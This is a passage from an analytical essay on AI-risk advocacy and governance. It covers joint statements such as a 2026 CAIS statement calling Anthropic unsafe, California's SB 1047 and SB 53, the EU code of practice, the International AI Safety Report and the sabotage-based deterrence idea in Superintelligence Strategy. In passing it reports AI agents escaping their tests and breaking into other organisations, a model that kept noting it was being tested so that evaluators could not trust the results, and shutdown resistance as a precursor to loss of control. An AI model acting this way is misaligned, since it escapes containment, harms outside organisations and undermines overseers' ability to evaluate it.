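| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Over 30,000 | No leading developer paused |
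| Extinction statement, May 2023 | CAIS | Priority for the risk of extinction | Over 350 at launch | Politicians quoted it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | FLI | A prohibition until superintelligence is safe and has public support | Over 100,000 | Companies kept trying to build it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A coalition that includes FLI | Humans in charge of AI | Over forty organisations | Too early to judge |
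| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | CAIS | Rejection of Anthropic's bid for power | Over 1,000 within a week | Anthropic completed a record share sale |

The last column lists what happened afterwards, which may have had other causes. Still, companies and donors seem more willing to do what a letter asks when they have to give up little.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS, which had previously warned about AI as a technology, warned about the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to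 reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. The list includes three Fields medallists, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Krueger, Max Tegmark of FLI, and Huw Price, who co-founded CSER, are among the well-known signatories from existential risk research. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the field's philosophy, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Hendrycks said these people "disagree on almost everything".

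This breadth is impressive, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret. The new statement contains at least four claims, compared with one in the 2023 statement, and a signatory might care about only one of them. Verdon, for example, presumably signed for some reason other than wanting AI development to slow down. A thousand signatures therefore show that many people distrust Anthropic, but not how many think it is likely to cause a catastrophe.

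The organiser has described its role inconsistently. In the press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the statement "was led by CAIS". The newsletter is more reliable on this point, because the statement's website gives CAIS email addresses for enquiries, including the press address from the 2023 release, and lists Hendrycks last among the prominent signatories. CAIS did sign, so "joined" is not false, but it makes CAIS sound like one supporter among many. This matters because readers give more weight to a coalition that forms by itself than to one that a campaigning organisation assembles.

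### How well the charges hold up

Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists "existential risks to humanity" among the dangers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. CAIS says the company also presented recursive self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with the charge that the company is racing, but it can't show whether Anthropic wants to be first or fears what would happen if a rival got there first.

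The charge about pledges is accurate, since in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. But FLI's panel made much the same criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is doubtful, because news outlets reported the change at the time.

Outsiders can only infer the motives behind Anthropic's lobbying, including whether it was self-serving. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a bill the company had drafted was stronger than the main alternative in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company could propose such a bill out of self-interest or because it sincerely prefers one national rule to fifty state ones.

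A direct reply from Anthropic is hard to find. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a general defence in October, when a critic asked why anyone should trust the company. He said Anthropic's strategy was a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for the others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). Anthropic had also told investors in the filing that its views on safety could make it a political target, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

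In the week after the statement, Amodei replied at length to a different accusation, that his company plans to hand power over to AI systems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early December Amodei had published an essay on slowing AI development, with five proposals for legislation and an account of steps Anthropic had taken alone. Those steps are relevant to the charge about pledges, particularly whether they bind the company to stop under stated conditions or can be dropped as the earlier promise was.

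### First place and not safe

Some readers will find the statement hard to reconcile with the field's own rankings. Anthropic came first in FLI's AI Safety Index in July, and one of its models had the best score when CAIS launched its Risk Index. Tegmark, who chairs FLI, and Krueger, who served on its grading panel, both signed the statement.

A company can rank first for safety and still be unsafe, because a ranking only compares it with other companies. Suppose nine dams have annual chances of failure ranging from 1 in 50 down to 1 in 1,000. The best is 20 times safer than the worst, but its chance of failure is still ten times the Bureau of Reclamation's usual guideline of 1 in 10,000. FLI's panel took roughly this view of Anthropic when it ranked the company first with a C+. The Risk Index doesn't measure how fast a company is trying to automate its own research.

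Mowshowitz, who had a low opinion of Anthropic's draft bill but admires some of its other decisions, had made the same point three weeks before the statement, that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and explained his view the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username, So8res (2026). Leaders of AI companies say that they can't stop the race but can at least run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure what is right in that position, but he argues that anyone who takes it on has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice, and that Anthropic has not done enough.

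The signatories say they named only Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", so their complaint is about the gap between its image and its conduct. That is a fair reason to criticise its advertising, but a poorer guide for an engineer choosing between a job at Anthropic and one at xAI, which got an F from FLI's panel, or for a hospital choosing a supplier. If the statement led them to choose a company with worse practices, it would do harm by its organisers' own standards.

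The statement also sets no standard that Anthropic or anyone else could meet. Its signatories could have listed the conditions for calling a company safe, such as a binding rule on when to stop and an outside body with the power to enforce it. Fewer people would probably have signed that version, but the public and Anthropic would have learned much more from it.

### Evidence that statements change anything

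Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled American adults a few days after CAIS published the 2023 extinction statement and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. This doesn't show that CAIS changed anyone's mind, since its own press release cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future.

Experiments are better evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then asked about their worries. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. However, signed statements may not affect people in the same way as headlines, and the effect may not last, since people in a survey answer within minutes.

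Somebody could test a real statement cheaply by showing it to a random half of a survey sample before asking about AI. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion close to evenly divided, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A shift of six points would be visible and a shift of two would not. The researchers could show a third group the same text without the names, to find out whether famous signatories make any difference.

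A single event may have more effect than any joint statement. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described a surge in public attention afterwards. Within days, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower development. Coxon's resignation may have been persuasive because he gave up his job, while most people risk very little by signing a statement. But AI agents had also escaped their tests and broken into other organisations that summer, and years of statements may have made people readier to believe him. The timing alone does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

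The MisAnthropic Statement had no obvious effect on investors. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most of any in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This is weak evidence of the statement's influence, because big investors had placed their orders before it appeared. Any effect on recruitment or lawmakers would take longer to show. The statement did get attention: Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, reported the critics' complaints alongside a photograph of protest messages outside the company's headquarters.

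### Present harms

The oldest complaint about these statements is that they draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues made it within days of the pause letter, arguing that talk of powerful future minds obscured companies' responsibility for exploited workers and biased systems. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argues that the company's safety policy has always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harms from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

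CAIS answered in 2023 that society has to deal with both immediate harms and catastrophic risks, and Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support him as far as public opinion goes. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. But legislatures have limited time, and a committee that spends its one AI hearing of the year on extinction will not spend it on benefit claimants whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected. The experiments can't show whether this happens, which would require a study of hearings and budgets.

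### Free advertising

Another suspicion is that warnings of extinction help AI companies attract investors by making their products seem very powerful. Executives who ask for regulation may also hope for rules that keep smaller competitors out.

The charge doesn't fit most of the people who signed in 2023. Professors of climate science had nothing to sell, and Hinton had just left Google. Meta had as much reason as its rivals to advertise its AI, but its leaders didn't sign. The charge is harder to dismiss for the executives who did, and CAIS now makes part of it. Its 2023 release listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei first among its notable signatories. Three years later it published a statement accusing Amodei's company of using safety to court investors. Amodei could have been sincere on both occasions, and a sincere warning can still help to sell shares. An assessor would do best to treat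 the executives' signatures as an admission that the risk is real, and to give them no weight as evidence that their companies are handling it well.

### What campaigning costs a research body

CAIS tests Anthropic's models and publishes the scores. It has now also publicly called Anthropic unsafe, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it will keep testing the models fairly. Its ties to Anthropic's competitors strengthen that doubt. They include the OpenAI grants, Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI, and an xAI co-founder who is among the statement's most prominent signatories. Nothing suggests that any of these ties prompted the statement, but they should still be listed next to it, in the same place as the email addresses.

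CAIS can reply that it has never claimed to be neutral. It has listed advocacy among its purposes since at least 2023, and an organisation that believed a company was endangering everyone would be expected to say so, not just publish benchmark scores. CAIS also ranked Anthropic's model first when its test results supported that, which a group with a grudge against the company might have avoided.

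That reply is good enough for CAIS, but it would not work for every organisation. METR depends on companies giving its staff access, and it would have trouble regaining access to Anthropic after signing a statement like this one. A university centre has to advise governments of all parties, but its researchers could sign as individuals. Price did this by signing with his own name and Cambridge title, which commits him and not CSER.

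The best protection for an organisation that both measures and campaigns is to let others repeat its measurements. CAIS could give an outside laboratory the full transcripts behind each Risk Index score and publish whatever the laboratory finds. If a new Claude model then dropped several places, readers could see whether the model or the marking had changed.

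## Bringing assessments into government and law

Joint statements give politicians a reason to pay attention but propose very little for them to do. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, quoted CAIS's extinction statement in a debate and said that hundreds of experts had signed it "recently", although it was more than two and a half years old (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). To change what a government does, researchers have to get a specific proposal to someone with the power to adopt it, and the result is usually much weaker than the original proposal.

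### Britain's national risk assessment

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the worst dangers facing the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For a long time, the assessment covered only the next two years. In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine the system, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave the committee a lot of evidence. Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, spoke about biosecurity and SJ Beard spoke about technology, while other researchers sent papers on extreme risks and horizon scanning, according to CSER.

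The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that the national assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". The committee wanted the government to have a Chief Risk Officer and to look five years ahead for all risks and 15 years ahead for the unlikely, slow-moving and most serious ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says its researchers and FHI's had recommended both a longer period and a Chief Risk Officer.

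The government adopted part of this. It agreed to assess some risks over five years but kept two years for malicious ones, because it considered the uncertainty beyond that unacceptably high (the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022)). The 2023 register followed this rule, and the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says the Lords inquiry and a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering informed the changes. The government promised only to consider a Chief Risk Officer. When a committee member asked in January 2023 about looking beyond five years, the minister agreed that the main focus was on the next five and offered to discuss it later (Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023)).

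The longer period changes little for steady dangers, because their probabilities all rise in the same proportion. A 1% chance each year, for example, becomes about 2% over two years and 4.9% over five. The longer period matters much more for a danger that does not exist yet. If a technology needs three more years to become dangerous, the probability that it causes harm within a two-year assessment period is zero.

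AI is that kind of technology, but the change helped less with assessing AI than with assessing floods or solar storms. The two-year limit still applies to malicious risks, including cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI's help. The register also leaves out gradual harms, which count as "chronic" risks, so the change applies mainly to AI accidents.

CSER can fairly claim to have contributed to the change but not to have caused it, since the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. CSER also had an unusually friendly audience, because two of the committee's twelve members were its co-founder Martin Rees and Des Browne, a CSER affiliate. A judge with such ties would have had to step aside. Parliament chooses committee members partly for their knowledge, and this committee published its members' interests, but readers of the report should still know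 about the connection.

### Controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments could control AI most easily through its hardware. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects, and a government can stop somebody from buying them. Only a handful of companies can make the chips, and inspectors can count them. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

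The report described twelve possible measures. Some, such as an international register of AI chips, would help governments see what developers are doing. Others would direct computing power towards useful research. The most drastic would enforce limits, for example by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run could start. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which measures, if any, were desirable, so the report's inclusion of a chip register is not an endorsement.

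CSER's part in this was small. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* lists it among the institutes that co-led the report. However, only one of the 19 authors, Shahar Avin, gave CSER as his affiliation, and he was not one of the eight primary authors. Five authors, including the first, worked at OpenAI, and the measures would have regulated OpenAI's training runs.

The report warned of threats to privacy and a possible black market in untraceable "ghost chips". It also warned that better algorithms could undermine any control on hardware. If the computing power needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years, which is much easier to hide. Chip controls would then only delay dangerous models, though a delay of a few years could be worthwhile.

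The closest thing to adoption so far is the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require exporters to have some way of checking whether advanced chips have been smuggled to places such as China. Legislators introduced it in May 2025. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), they were still negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill on 18 November 2026.

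The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for the bill by arguing that location checks would let American companies export more chips and keep American AI dominant. A senator who dismisses the risk of extinction from AI could accept that argument. But the argument could also help speed up AI, which should trouble an organisation worried about extinction.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, one of the association's members, had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill describes inspections as "periodic", and an owner who knows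 when the inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips. Inspections are only one of several methods the government could choose.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared review of the evidence on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the review and has ultimate responsibility for its text. He and his colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computer science institute.

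Most of the 33 writers worked at universities or general research institutes, and none gave an AI company as their affiliation. At least nine came from organisations that specialise in advanced AI and its risks: Apollo Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Epoch AI, GovAI, the KIRA Center, SaferAI and, with two writers, Forethought. No writers came from CSER or CAIS, though Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hendrycks were informal reviewers. Sayash Kapoor was a writer and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, so two of the best-known critics of extinction probabilities had a chance to object.

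Outside specialists review early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Unlike Bengio's team, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change needs governments to approve its summary for policymakers line by line. That procedure is slow and tends to soften the wording, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown. Bengio's team can write what it thinks the evidence supports, but governments are free to ignore its report.

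The panel included nominees from 29 countries, among them China, India and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States nominated someone for the first edition but is not on this list. Nominating an expert is a weak form of support, though people often say that the 29 governments "back" the report. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. The United Kingdom has a larger role because its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

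The report makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps keep countries with very different politics involved, and it makes the evidence harder to dismiss as campaigning. But a minister who learns from it that models increasingly recognise safety tests has to look elsewhere for advice on how to respond.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries in May 2026 to agree on priorities for technical research. The result was *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). The steering committee included Bengio, Max Tegmark of FLI and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the Consensus lists employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors.

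Its chapter on risk assessment acknowledges that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do, and that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a particular harmful ability. In one example, Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6. The model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence about its real alignment.

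The chapter also covers what benchmarks miss. A company that discovers alarming behaviour might act on it quickly or play it down, so assessors should examine the company's procedures, but such audits are still uncommon. Records of real use can also give early warnings. In one study, talk of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum nearly six months before the mainstream press reported it. The chapter acknowledges that assessing loss of control is still more prediction than empirical science, though researchers can measure possible precursors such as resistance to being shut down.

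The most useful proposal is a secure testing system that would prevent the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them. The contributors think suitable methods exist and that the main obstacle is building and adopting them.

The Singapore Consensus was easier to reach than a treaty would have been, because almost everyone at such a meeting, including the people who would do the work, gains if funders accept that more research is needed. The organisers revised the draft after several rounds of comments but published no votes or dissents, so outsiders can't tell how many participants objected to a given passage. The contributors concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If that is right, more research will not be enough, and somebody also has to make companies use those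 methods.

### SB 1047

California was the first to try, in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. Outside groups in California can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three co-sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

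The final version covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess before release whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

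Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people did not have to believe in killer robots to support the bill, since AI could also help hackers attack critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law for only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The point has some force, since Sastry and colleagues had listed small models with dangerous abilities among the limits of controlling computing power. But it supports adding a rule for small models and doesn't explain why large ones should have none. A year later Newsom signed a law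 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a policy. Wiener put many of their ideas into a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025 (Encode AI (2025)). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor (Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025)). The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor the new bill.

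SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious incidents to the state. The law leaves out the earlier bill's duty to withhold a dangerous model, its annual audit and its shutdown requirement.

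Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement to publish assessments of models that a company uses only internally, and the state instead receives summaries of those assessments in confidence. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue and might not deter a company that isn't already inclined to comply.

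New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The New York law is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new state office will oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

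The word "catastrophic" covers smaller harms in SB 53 than in the 2025 Delphi study. SB 53 applies it to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is still far short of extinction. A company's statement that it has assessed "catastrophic risk" under California law therefore does not show whether it has considered existential risk.

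### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

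That chapter follows much the same order as the ISO standard for dams and factories:

- **Identification.** The provider must always consider four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
- **Analysis.** For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model, writes out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It keeps watching after release.
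- **Evaluation.** It compares the result with limits that it set in advance, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back.

The provider sends a report to the EU's AI Office when it releases the model and keeps the report up to date. The provider must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to another that has already proved safe.

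| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release | Yes | Yes, under the company's own framework | Yes, with four risks that every provider must cover |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | Yes, by the provider's own limits |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
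| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The EU code is the most demanding of the rules now in force. Its main weakness is that each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. Two AI companies could find the same danger in their models, reach opposite conclusions about whether it is acceptable, and both be following the code. The Bureau of Reclamation, by contrast, applies one guideline to all its dams.

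### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Some advice goes directly to national security officials. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. Schmidt's foundation had funded prizes at CAIS, and Hendrycks advised Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power could tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and everyone might die if the attempt went wrong.

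"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state threatened by a rival's AI project could sabotage it. The state might begin with spying and secret interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests something like it already exists. It advises governments to make the arrangement more stable by explaining in advance what they would do, building data centres away from cities, and eventually agreeing on inspections. It also recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

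Researchers at RAND doubted the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction deters a country from launching missiles, which its enemy would see, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter a research project. A state would therefore have to attack before anyone had been harmed, which is closer to preventive war.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states could not see clearly enough what their rivals were doing. METR's work at Anthropic supports him. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, with access that a foreign intelligence service would seldom have, and could still give only a wide range for how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before.

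Poor information also leads to false alarms. Suppose a state watches ten foreign AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. Its spies detect a real bid 80% of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless project 10% of the time. On average, they will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, also of CAIS, replied later in 2025 that deterrence has never required certainty. A government may hold back even if it sees only a moderate chance that a rival would notice and respond. They also argued that intelligence services have many sources, including staff at AI companies, and that states will feel threatened by one another's AI projects whether or not anyone writes a doctrine.

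The reply shows that the threat could deter a cautious government, but it does not remove the danger of attacking the wrong data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, which is what Cremer and Kemp mean by response risk. The advice on inspections and clear communication is worth following even for those who reject the rest, because it would make mistakes less likely. A risk model that includes sabotage as a safeguard should also include the possibility that sabotage starts a war.

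### What governments have taken over

Much of the testing that nonprofits pioneered now takes place in government institutes. In January 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute helps the government identify emerging risks (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Governments are well suited to testing because they can hire specialists with security clearance, compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, and keep dangerous results private.

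The new laws also create work for private evaluators, since the EU code normally requires outside evaluation and SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether they used it. This could give evaluators an income that doesn't depend on a few donors. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, it may prefer one that seldom finds problems, as companies have sometimes done with financial auditors. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but not every evaluator could afford to do the same.

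Research organisations still do most of the work on existential risk itself. None of the laws requires an estimate of the probability of extinction, and officials have little reason to publish one, since it would alarm the public and might later prove embarrassing. Governments are also unlikely to give companies public grades or criticise their own plans. Incident reports and pre-release tests are poorly suited to the slow pathways, in which people gradually lose control without any single incident. If nonprofits stopped studying these subjects, there is no obvious official body to take over.

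### Has a small network captured policy?

Critics say a few donors and researchers have gained too much influence over AI policy. In 2023 Politico reported that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. Another Lords committee warned in February 2024 that worries about safety were narrowing the British government's approach, and a think tank had criticised the Bletchley Park summit for its emphasis on existential risk (ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*).

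"Capture" usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is meant to regulate. If this network had captured policy in the sense its critics intend, it should have been able to pass laws that cost companies a lot of money, but it mostly hasn't. The SB 1047 veto is the clearest defeat. SB 53 did not revive that bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, and legislators removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act. Britain did not create a Chief Risk Officer when the Lords committee asked for one.

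The field's successes have either cost companies less or had other powerful supporters. Lengthening Britain's risk assessment cost companies nothing. Anthropic supported SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and follow the kind of framework that leading developers already had. If any group captured that bill, it was more likely the companies than the research organisations. The chip bill got as far as it did because many members of Congress want to slow China down.

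The EU code is the best evidence on the other side, because it is fairly demanding and people close to existential risk research helped write it. Bengio chaired the group on reducing technical risks, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on governance. However, the code only spells out duties that elected legislators had already put into the AI Act.

The critics have a stronger case when they complain about who decides which risks officials study. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped to steer the Singapore Consensus, led part of the work on the EU code and signed CAIS's extinction statement. He is well qualified for all of these roles, but the resulting documents are not four independent opinions. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered,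 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team did this after wide consultation, and a new UN panel will cover the broader subjects, but a minister who reads only this report will learn less about them.

Removing these people from official work would lose much expertise. It would be better to appoint more critics, as Bengio's team did with Kapoor and Narayanan, and to replace chairs more often. Panels should also list both their members' financial interests and the public statements they have signed, since campaigning can commit people to a conclusion as firmly as owning shares can.
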